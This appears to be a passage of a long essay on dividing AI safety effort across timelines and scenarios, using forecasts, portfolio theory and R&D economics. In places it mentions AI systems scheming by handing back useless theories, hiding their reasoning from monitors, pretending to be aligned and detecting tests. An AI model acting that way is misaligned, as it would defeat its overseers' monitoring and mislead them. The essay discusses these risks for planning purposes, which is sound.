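|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 21% | 28% |

With the weakest multipliers, the early period gets about half the weight Levin gives it, and the period after 2036 gets slightly more weight than any other. The case for concentrating on early worlds therefore depends heavily on a survey about a different topic.

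Some decisions are less sensitive to the multipliers. Levin gives the example of someone choosing between starting a policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036, with no benefit after that. If they assume that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options are equal, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. If they instead weight years by the importance of the decisions made in them, the degree is slightly better, scoring 63 (1.4 times the 45% of importance that falls in 2029–2036) to 60. With Levin's multiplier of 3 for the early period, going straight to work is better, by 90 to 63.

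Going straight to work still comes out ahead if the early multiplier is only 1.5, with a total of 67.5 against 63. The two options are equal at 1.2, so skipping the degree is better for someone who thinks early work is a quarter more valuable than later work. This result depends on the degree, since one that doubled a person's effectiveness would tie with going straight to work at Levin's multiplier of 3.

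### The case for slower work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord explained in 2014 why some work is better done early and other work late. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or approach, or do something others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

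Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. People can correct a field's course before it has gone far in the wrong direction, learn skills they will use for decades, or recruit others who go on to recruit more. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in a long series of stages, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last reason.

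He wrote when the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. He concluded that the next decade's effort should go mainly to growth and course-setting, with more specialised research later. Under his theory, the best use of effort therefore changes as the date gets closer. If powerful AI is two years away, technical researchers have little left to gain by waiting for a clearer view, and a recruit who needs five years of training will be ready too late.

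In 2026 Ord argued that nobody knows which of these situations we are in. He thinks a wide distribution over timelines is the right response to lasting disagreement among experts. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He uses the term to mean AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

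Even forecasters known for short timelines had wide distributions when Ord wrote. He calculated that one of Kokotajlo's forecasts gave AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work a 28% chance of arriving in the US presidential term then under way, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By that forecast, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

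Ord thinks late arrival would also change which plans make sense. By 2035 China might make its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and other companies might lead the industry. Unemployment caused by AI could have made strict regulation popular. People planning for such a world should rely less on the present leaders of companies and governments, and avoid predictions that would discredit them if several more years passed without a transformation. This is a problem for Greenblatt's claim that short-timeline work transfers well. Better monitoring methods would still be useful in 2035, but a campaign that had told lawmakers to expect disaster by 2028 might have lost their trust.

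Ord's example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no risk of being late. He guesses that somebody whose best project takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

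The 80% covers only the chance of being too late. Ord acknowledges that early work has another advantage while the field is neglected, and this could be large for a book. On Levin's leverage-weighted figures, only about 38% of the weight falls after 2031, when a book begun at the end of 2026 would start to have an effect, so the book would need to be more than two and a half times as good as the best quick project to compete. If decisions are weighted by importance alone, about 66% of the weight falls after 2031, and the book would need to be only one and a half times as good.

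He also suspects that people in AI safety are now betting on early arrival, not just insuring against it. He would like governments, universities and civil society to do more about early arrival, but thinks the people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that need five years or more. He admits he can't see everything the field is doing. Levin suspects the field's division of effort is not far from the one he calculated.

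One respondent to Ord thought the field was badly prepared for powerful AI to arrive early. In this respondent's view, too many people work on alignment and too few try to delay powerful AI, while those who study the other problems it raises rarely ask how anyone could solve them in time. To settle the dispute, somebody would have to count how many people work on projects that should produce results within two, five and ten years.

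### What the survivors would inherit

Both Levin and Greenblatt mainly compare how far people can reduce risk in each period. The research note Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise be good. They call this takeover impact:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

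People can also improve the future that follows if humans stay in control, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI. That is trajectory impact:

trajectory impact = improvement in the value of the future × chance of avoiding takeover

Taylor and MacAskill compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they estimate the chance of passing each of four tests, assuming no takeover and that humanity has passed the earlier tests. They multiply these probabilities to get a rough value for the future, where 1 means humanity is certain to pass all four. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell.

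| Estimates by Taylor / MacAskill | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
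| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but that doesn't change the order of the dates.)

Both authors rate 2035 highest. If AI research is automated by 2027, they expect capabilities to rise suddenly, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027 and 7% for 2045. But China is more likely to lead by 2045, and they both think extreme concentration of power is much more likely if it does.

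On Taylor's figures, the 2035 future is worth 29% more than the 2027 future (0.27/0.21), and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more (0.068/0.044). Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 world should therefore prefer to work on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. This assumes the two dates are equally likely, because Forethought leaves probabilities aside.

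Levin's multiplier of 3 would pass both thresholds, but a multiplier of 1.5 would pass only Taylor's. If Levin's figures measure only the reduction in risk, they also need a correction for the value of the future. On MacAskill's estimates, Levin's 3 would fall to just under 2, close to the middle set of multipliers in the earlier table.

These results depend heavily on judgements about whose values are good enough. MacAskill's figures in that row are so low because he gives some weight to the view that only broadly utilitarian values qualify. Without the row, the thresholds fall to about 15% for Taylor and 28% for MacAskill. Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 future first. They consider the general point about the value of the future more important than their numbers.

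Taylor and MacAskill give researchers and funders different advice. Researchers and policy experts who already know the field can start at once, and such people would be scarce if timelines are short. Taylor and MacAskill think they could plausibly pass the threshold, so they should work on the earlier dates. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well on a short timeline. With more time, they could build up organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of controllable AIs to do research, so they should aim closer to 2035.

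Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour 2045 for trajectory impact. They expect the chance of avoiding takeover to rise as society learns more and invests more in safety. If that chance were 50% in an early world and 80% in a late one, the same improvement to the future would be worth 1.6 times as much in the late world. However, today's safety researchers would probably have less influence by then, especially if governments or Chinese companies ran the leading projects. Today's models may also be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing.

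Greenblatt said the objection to his view that he took most seriously was that much more effort should go into improving the future after takeover is avoided, where longer timelines may offer more leverage. He didn't agree, but was very uncertain.

### Leaving unfinished research to AI

A project that would take people twenty years may still be useful if AI arrives in two. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people can hand unfinished work to AI systems that do research. With even an incomplete theory, people can ask for something specific and rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument applies particularly to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and decide, which has few immediate uses.

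Researchers who accept this argument could state open problems clearly, explain what would count as a solution, and leave the heavy engineering until AI makes it easy. In his plan, Hobbhahn similarly suggested that researchers might write 100 project proposals for AI systems to carry out instead of running many experiments themselves. He hadn't thought the idea through and said the counterarguments might be overwhelming.

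The most direct objection is that this research takes time away from work on current models and policy. A critic of the post accepted that an AI would do better with a half-finished paper than with nothing, but estimated that short timelines reduce the value of such research by a factor of ten. The critic also worried that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will still matter.

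Someone also has to give the AI the task and the computing power. One participant in the discussion expected companies to use their best systems mainly for their own projects, so researchers would need to persuade company leaders that a line of work is worth pursuing. Another replied that several companies compete, and that outsiders could use any publicly available model. That reply would be weaker if Anthropic and OpenAI kept future frontier models internal, an option their staff have debated.

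The hardest objection is that the AI may be misaligned. A scheming system could return a plausible but useless theory, and people who couldn't have finished the work themselves might not notice. The handoff can therefore succeed only if the first powerful research AI meets Hobbhahn's second condition. People can improve the odds by choosing problems where answers are much easier to check than to find, such as mathematical questions whose answers a computer can verify. But agent foundations also involves deciding whether a mathematical definition captures what people mean by a goal or an agent, which a proof can't settle.

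### What the forecasts of late 2026 change

During 2026 some of the best-known forecasts moved to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful for programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published the same month. He warned that his guesses were unstable.

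*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an automated coder will arrive by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to about 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, a rate the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the growth takes 15 months and the automated coder arrives in late 2027.

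Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to their forecasts on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put his median at the end of 2028. The testing organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group concluded that this speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario. In August they had judged overall progress to be slower than in the scenario, at 70–90% of its pace.

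Other forecasters still expect a much longer wait. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how to grade such predictions, Lee (2026) reports an April and May survey of a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. Their median forecast was 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. That milestone differs from automated AI research, but the difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

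The panel's record gives some reason to expect AI sooner than the panel does. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But success over only 18 months doesn't prove that anybody can predict a full transformation of society.

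These forecasts affect the first column of Levin's calculation. Greenblatt's 15% for decisions before 2029 accompanied an estimated chance of about one in four that AI research would be automated by September 2028. If that chance is now above one in two, it would be reasonable to double the 15% to 30% and reduce the other periods' probabilities in proportion. The early period would then get 65% of the total weight under Levin's multipliers and 43% under the weakest ones. The two-year degree would lose by 67 to 52 even if early work got no extra weight.

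One reason not to push the figures this far is that, since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows down. If there is a 60% chance of automation in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance that governments or companies slow down in time, the overall chance is 48%. A planner who uses the 60% has already assumed that the preferred strategy fails.

Leverage may also fall as the date approaches. When Coefficient Giving surveyed its staff in 2024, more than four years remained before 2029, and now two remain. Taylor and MacAskill thought that efforts to prevent takeover had most leverage if AI research was two to ten years from automation. A date in 2027 was near the lower end of that range when they wrote in January, but is now below it. Existing monitoring tools can still help within a year, but a new organisation probably can't. On the November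 forecast, a one-year programme to prepare verification technology for a treaty would probably finish after AI research was automated, even if it began now.

That programme could still be worth starting, because Levin's point about deadlines applies here too. If AI systems take over research in late 2027, companies and governments may make their most important decisions in 2028 or later, including how much control to give those systems and whether to stop. Work finished by the end of 2028 could still be in time for some of those decisions.

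## Dividing effort: what portfolio theory does and does not support

A planner who has weighted several worlds by probability and leverage still has to decide how many people should work on each. If one world has 60% of the weight, it could get 60% of the people, all of them, or something in between. The main reason investors spread their money doesn't apply to someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, so people in AI safety, who often talk about hedging their bets or holding a portfolio of projects, need a different reason to spread effort.

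### Why investors diversify

In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) proposed that investors want a high expected return but dislike variance, which measures how widely the actual return may differ from the expected one. He rejected the rule of maximising expected return alone because he thought diversification was plainly sensible. An investor who follows that rule puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return and never has a reason to prefer a mixture.

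Diversification reduces variance because securities don't all rise and fall together. If two shares each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20%, an investor who puts half the money into each still expects 8%. The standard deviation of the combined holding falls to 14.1% if the shares move independently and to 17.3% if their correlation is 0.5, but stays at 20% if their correlation is 1.

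The number of holdings can matter less than how they move together. Markowitz pointed out that a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size that also includes utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. If every pair of shares in a portfolio of sixty like those above had a correlation of 0.5, the portfolio's standard deviation would be 14.3%, slightly higher than for two independent shares. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976) he called this limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance".

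A planner who cares only about whether humanity avoids AI takeover faces two possible outcomes. If *p* is the chance of success, the variance is *p* × (1 − *p*). Because *p* already determines the variance, the planner has no reason to consider it separately. Trying to reduce it anyway could lead to absurd choices, such as refusing to raise the chance of success from 10% to 30% because the variance would rise from 0.09 to 0.21.

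Markowitz assumed that diversification was sensible and looked for an aim that would justify it. Safety planners already have an aim, and it is close to the rule he rejected, maximizing expected return, so his argument does not give them a reason to diversify. Uncertainty about which world is coming is not enough of a reason either. If a world's weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the planner should treat it as 0.6, unless there is a chance to learn more before committing people.

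Planners may have other reasons to avoid variance. For example, a charity may lose its funding if all its projects fail in the same year, and some planners prefer a decision rule that limits their regret. But neither reason implies that spreading effort out will by itself make catastrophe less likely.

Safety work also differs from finance because safety projects often change one another's value, as in the earlier example of extending the American lead and winning China's trust. Markowitz noted that his argument against the simple rule assumes a security's return doesn't depend on what the investor owns. Buying railway shares, for example, doesn't make a mine less productive.

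### Diminishing returns

A better argument for dividing effort is that each additional hour of work on a problem usually achieves less than the one before. The argument is stronger when these returns diminish faster.

Suppose there are three mutually exclusive worlds, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each weight combines the world's probability with people's leverage in it. Let *w* be a world's weight, *x* its share of the total effort, and *f*(*x*) what that share achieves. The planner wants to maximize the sum of *w* × *f*(*x*) over the three worlds.

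At the best split, moving an hour from one world to another can't raise the sum. The last hour must therefore be worth the same in every world that gets any effort, which means *w* × *f*′(*x*) must be equal across those worlds, where *f*′ is the slope of the returns.

| Returns | Effect of doubling the effort | Condition for the best split | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, *f* = *x* | Doubles the result | None: the largest weight wins | 100 / 0 / 0 |
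| Square root, *f* = √*x* | Multiplies the result by 1.41 | *x* proportional to *w*² | 78 / 20 / 2 |
| Logarithmic, *f* = ln *x* | Adds a fixed amount | *x* proportional to *w* | 60 / 30 / 10 |

With linear returns, the slope is constant, so an hour spent on the first world is always worth 0.6, against 0.3 and 0.1 for the others, and the first world gets all the effort. With square-root returns, the slope is 1/(2√*x*), and setting *w*/(2√*x*) equal across the worlds makes each share proportional to the square of its weight. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so the shares are 78%, 20% and 2%. With logarithmic returns, the slope is 1/*x*, so the shares match the weights.

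Of these three cases, only logarithmic returns justify dividing people in proportion to the weights. On the earlier assumption that low political will is more likely, Greenblatt's Plan D had 50% of the value, Plan C 24% and Plan E 19%. Under square-root returns, the best division would put 72% of the effort into Plan D, 16% into Plan C and 10% into Plan E. Plan B would get about 1% and Plan A almost nothing.

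Nobody has measured the returns to safety work, so planners have to guess which curve applies. A moderate error in that guess lowers the score only slightly. With square-root returns and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best split scores 0.678. A planner who wrongly assumed logarithmic returns and chose a 60/30/10 split would score 0.661, less than 3% below the best. Giving each world an equal third scores 0.577, which is worse in this example than the 0.600 from putting everything into the first world.

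Under the logarithmic curve, giving a world no effort is also infinitely bad, so the best allocation always assigns somebody to every world, however small its weight. But a world with a weight of 0.001 may deserve no one.

### Teams that are too small, and work that others have done

These curves assume that the first hour in a new area is the most productive, which is often false. Someone who wants to prepare verification equipment for a treaty has to learn the hardware, find a laboratory and win the trust of officials before producing anything useful. When an area needs this much initial work, there is more reason to concentrate effort on fewer areas.

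With 100 people and square-root returns, the best split was 78/20/2. If a team of fewer than five achieves nothing, the two people working on the third world are wasted, and the planner should add three more. The resulting 76/19/5 split scores 0.676, compared with 0.671 for dropping the third world and dividing people 80/20. If a team needs at least ten people, staffing the third world takes too many from the other two. A 72/18/10 split scores 0.668, so dropping the third world is better. A field of 1,000 people wouldn't face this choice, because 2% of it is twenty people.

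Most planners also control only a small part of the total effort. The splits in the table are for the whole field's effort once it has been divided as it should be, but a new funder should start from how it is divided now. Suppose 100 people already work on the three worlds, with 90 on the first, 8 on the second and 2 on the third. Where should ten newcomers go?

With logarithmic returns, one more person adds 0.6/90 in the first world, 0.3/8 in the second and 0.1/2 in the third. The last value is the highest, at 0.05, so the first newcomer should go to the third world, even though it has the smallest weight. Of the ten newcomers, seven should go to the second world and three to the third. With square-root returns, all ten should go to the second. No newcomers should go to the first world in either case, although it has more weight than the other two combined. A funder who applied the ideal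 percentages to the newcomers would send six of them there under logarithmic returns and eight under square-root returns.

This calculation requires knowing what other people are working on, and the dispute between Ord and his respondent about early and late timelines showed how unsure people in the field are about that. A rough count of who works on what could change where the next person should go more than another careful estimate of the weights.

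### A diversified community of specialists

Individuals can rarely follow such percentages in their own work. Someone who gave 2% of a 40-hour week to the third world would have 48 minutes for it, hardly enough to keep up with the reading. But a community of a hundred can diversify this way while its members specialise, with two of them working on that world full time. For one person, returns are also close to linear, because a single career barely changes how crowded an area is. That person should usually choose the area where the next worker would achieve most, given their own skills.

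A community won't necessarily divide its effort well if everyone reasons alone. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can either use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them. If only model-building can solve the problem, the community fails.

Kitcher gives each method a limit *p*, its chance of success with unlimited workers, and supposes that *n* workers have a chance of *p* × (1 − e^−*kn*). The number *k* measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumes that the two methods can't both work. With *N* workers in all, the best number for the more promising method is

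*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

If that comes to more than *N*, everyone should use the more promising method. With 100 chemists and limits of 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, the results are:

| Speed of response, *k* | Best split | Chance of success | Chance if all 100 use X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57 / 43 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 85 / 15 | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| 0.005 | 100 / 0 | 24% | 24% |

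If a method responds quickly to added people, the first few dozen achieve most of what it can offer, and the rest do more good elsewhere. If methods respond slowly, the better one can still use everyone. In the middle row, the 85/15 split gains less than one percentage point, so it may not be worth a long argument.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of workers before progress speeds up. A community choosing between two such methods should divide if it has enough workers to exhaust the potential of both, but everyone should work on the better method if it could use them all.

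A few unreasonable people can even help a field. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks science was better off for it. AI safety might likewise benefit if a few researchers keep working on a plan that most of their colleagues have given up.

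Ambition can also help. If the chemists compete for a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, a crowded method becomes less attractive. In the first row of the table, self-interested chemists would settle at a split of about 72 to 28. Their chance of success would be 81%, close to the best possible.

This mechanism fails if a new approach needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person who switches alone achieves nothing and has no chance of winning the prize. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole group. In AI safety, a funder could do the same by hiring ten people at once to work on a neglected scenario. Asking ten researchers to switch separately might fail even if all ten agreed that someone should work on it.

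The calculation assumes that people know how promising each approach is. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a later research project with almost the same name, criticises Kitcher's model. It describes science as a landscape that researchers don't know at first and learn about by exploring. That is closer to the position of safety researchers, who don't know *k* for interpretability or diplomacy. It also gives them a reason to send a few people to explore areas that look unpromising, since some may turn out to be better than they look.

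### Plans that fail together

The three worlds in the allocation model were mutually exclusive, but within a single world, several plans may be available at once, and any one of them might be enough. In that case, Markowitz's warning about railway shares does apply, even to a planner who doesn't care about variance.

If three routes to a good outcome each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works depends on how correlated their outcomes are.

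| Relation between the routes | Calculation | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 − 0.7³ | 66% |
| All need one assumption that holds half the time, and each then works 60% of the time | 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) | 47% |
| They succeed or fail together | 0.3 | 30% |

In the middle case, the chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however many routes people add, because all of them fail if the assumption is false. A fourth route of the same kind raises the chance from 47% to 49%, while an independent route with only a 10% chance of working raises it to 52%. Adding a weak plan can therefore help more than adding another strong one, if the weak plan fails for different reasons.

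Shared assumptions are easy to find in safety work. Close monitoring, AI control and emergency shutdown all rely on somebody noticing that a system is misbehaving. If models learn to hide their reasoning, as some have according to Mills's sources, all three become weaker at once. Treaties, national regulation and voluntary commitments all require leaders to give something up for safety. An organisation that funds one project of each of these six kinds may therefore have closer to two independent lines of defence than six.

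Positive correlation makes a plan more likely to succeed when all its parts must work. A plan with eight conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, succeeds 43% of the time if the conditions are independent (0.9 to the power of 8) and 90% of the time if they hold or fail together. Assuming independence can therefore make such a plan look more fragile than it is, although it can also make a group of alternative plans look safer than it is.

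### Eight conditions in Google DeepMind's plan

Michael Dickens applied this kind of reasoning to a real plan in *We need breadth first AI safety plans*. Dickens distinguishes depth-first plans, which describe one path in detail, from breadth-first plans, which cover what to do if parts of the path are blocked. His main example is Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, to his knowledge the best from any of the leading companies. He finds that it depends on at least eight conditions:

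1. AI capabilities improve fairly predictably, without large jumps.
2. After stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to make them safe.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities if they exist.
5. Developers can align the AI they use for alignment research, or spot its misalignment easily, or use it safely without aligning it.
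6. Google will devote enough computing power to alignment research when it could do something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment doesn't itself threaten human existence.
8. An AI below superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens argues that the whole plan fails if any one of these eight conditions is false, which is too strict for some of them. A moderate jump in capabilities might make the plan less likely to work without ruining it, and Google could spend somewhat too little on alignment and still succeed. Dickens acknowledges that the joint probability is what matters and that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to it. The 43% figure is illustrative, since neither Dickens nor Google has published probabilities for the conditions.

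The conditions are clearly not independent, and the events of 2026 suggest how several could fail for the same reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thinks this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Fast automated research would directly threaten the first two conditions, and it could also threaten the fourth by leaving testers less time to examine each model. If these three conditions tend to hold or fail together, the plan is more likely to succeed than it would be if they were independent, but a single development could remove much of that chance.

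Some evidence also favours the plan. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, trained other models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as privacy violations. It found fixes for all ten that improved the benchmark results without making the models less capable. This makes the eighth condition somewhat more plausible. But the experiment dealt with failures that people already know how to measure, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research enormously challenging.

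The fifth condition is more robust than the others because it offers three ways to succeed. If these had independent chances of 60%, 50% and 30%, at least one would work 86% of the time. But the three could fail together, since an AI that is good at hiding its goals may be hard to align, hard to catch and hard to use safely. If the two weaker options worked only when the first did, the figure would be just 60%. A commenter on the post pointed out that if each generation of AI has to align the next, the step must succeed repeatedly. With a 95% chance each time, ten steps in a row would all succeed about 60% of the time.

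Google's plan deliberately includes two lines of defence. The first is meant to keep the model from pursuing the wrong goals, and the second, AI control, is meant to prevent harm if the first fails. Dickens approves of this and wants similar breadth at every level. He proposes three actions that each depend on a different condition, so that any one of them can still work if the other two fail. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that at least one action succeeds is 87.5%, compared with 50% for a single action.

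This scheme ignores how many people each action needs. If each needs 60 people and only 100 are available, the community can carry out only one, and dividing everyone equally would leave all three understaffed. Spreading effort widely looks best for measures that need few resources and don't interfere with other work. Another commenter gave the example of writing stories and essays about well-behaved AI for companies to use in training, which probably wouldn't have a large effect but would hardly get in anyone's way. The only person the commenter knew to have tried this publicly had a grant to produce $5,000 worth of science fiction.

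Dickens would like AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. He also suggests that governments require companies to plan for a list of scenarios, such as different speeds of AI progress. The objection about effort doesn't rule out these requests, because writing a second plan takes far fewer people than carrying it out. But the written plan would be of limited use if it needed years of preparation that nobody had begun.

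### Trying several designs at once

Economists who studied military research in the 1950s and 1960s worked out when it is worth starting several projects and dropping the weaker ones later. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) retells an example that Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

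With one prototype, the air force's expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. A second prototype raises the chance of having at least one good design from 40% to 64%, which lowers the expected cost to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. With three prototypes, the expected cost is about $91 million and the expected time is about 46 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three is the best number.

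The air force in Nelson's example benefits from developing several prototypes even if it does not dislike variance, because it can choose among them after testing. Each additional prototype helps less than the last. The second raises the chance of at least one good design by 24 percentage points, and the third raises it by another 14.

Scherer objected that Nelson had ignored the option of trying designs one after another. An air force that builds a second prototype only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is also poor, expects to spend $80.4 million and take 65.7 months. That is cheaper than any parallel strategy but slower. On these figures, working in sequence is better only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

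The atomic bomb project shows how hard it can be to tell early which method will work best. American authorities began with five ways of producing fissile material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. Four reached production. The experts' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the experts considered the centrifuge one of the two best methods, but less than a year later the government cancelled the centrifuge production plant.

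The summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment fits the first two conditions well. It fits the third if a prototype is a small research project, but not if it is a separate company training its own frontier models. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which uncertainty justifies some duplicate research, but rival firms may do more of it than is good for society.

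Parallel safety research is most useful on problems where early tests can distinguish good designs from bad ones, such as catching known attacks with a monitor. If the air force had learned nothing from the prototype tests in Nelson's example, a second prototype would have added $10 million to the cost and saved no time. Alignment research can face the same problem, because a method may pass every test on today's models and fail on a smarter one that can detect testing. When early tests are uninformative, researchers may have to keep several approaches going until the end, which costs much more.

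The time available also affects how many approaches to start at once. In one of Scherer's models, each project has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants a 95% chance overall. The cheapest schedule over six periods starts 6 projects in the first period and increases to 17 in the last. Spreading the projects out saves money because an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. But if AI research is automated in 2027, as the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect, there may be time for only one or two rounds. With so little time, people should start more approaches at once, even though most of the work will turn out to be unnecessary.

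### Anthropic's portfolio of 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the company's safety research as a portfolio. It rejects betting on any one view of how hard alignment is and sets out three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce nearer-term harms, and perhaps help policymakers with wider risks |
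| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system more capable than humans | Gather evidence that safety techniques fail, and sound the alarm so that institutions stop dangerous development |

Anthropic wanted its research to improve matters mainly in the intermediate scenarios, where it expected safety research to have the greatest effect. The earlier log-odds calculation also supports focusing on worlds of middling difficulty. The word "portfolio" is therefore a little misleading, because the argument is about where research has the most effect and doesn't depend on reducing variance. The document gives no probabilities for the three scenarios, so outsiders couldn't check whether the company divided its staff according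 to its beliefs.

The portfolio also included research into which scenario is true. Anthropic expected that its methods might eventually produce models that appeared aligned even under very hard tests. That result would fit both an optimistic scenario and one of the most pessimistic, in which the model is only pretending to be aligned. The company hoped to distinguish the two through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Knowing which scenario is true could be more useful than a slightly better division of effort, because the company could then move people to where they were needed.

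The portfolio's weakness is that its parts affect one another. Anthropic has to build frontier models to study their problems. Building them may be the only way to find a solution in an intermediate scenario, but it brings the danger closer in a pessimistic one. The company recognised in 2023 that safety-motivated research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Work for the most likely scenario can therefore make outcomes worse in the others, a problem investors don't face when they add a second share to a portfolio.

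Anthropic's public position in late 2026 keeps the outline but puts more emphasis on the pace of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company's theory of change is the same as when it began. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but now wants slower progress. He had argued in his September essay that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from today's models. That argument assumes something like the intermediate scenario, in which time and effort are enough.

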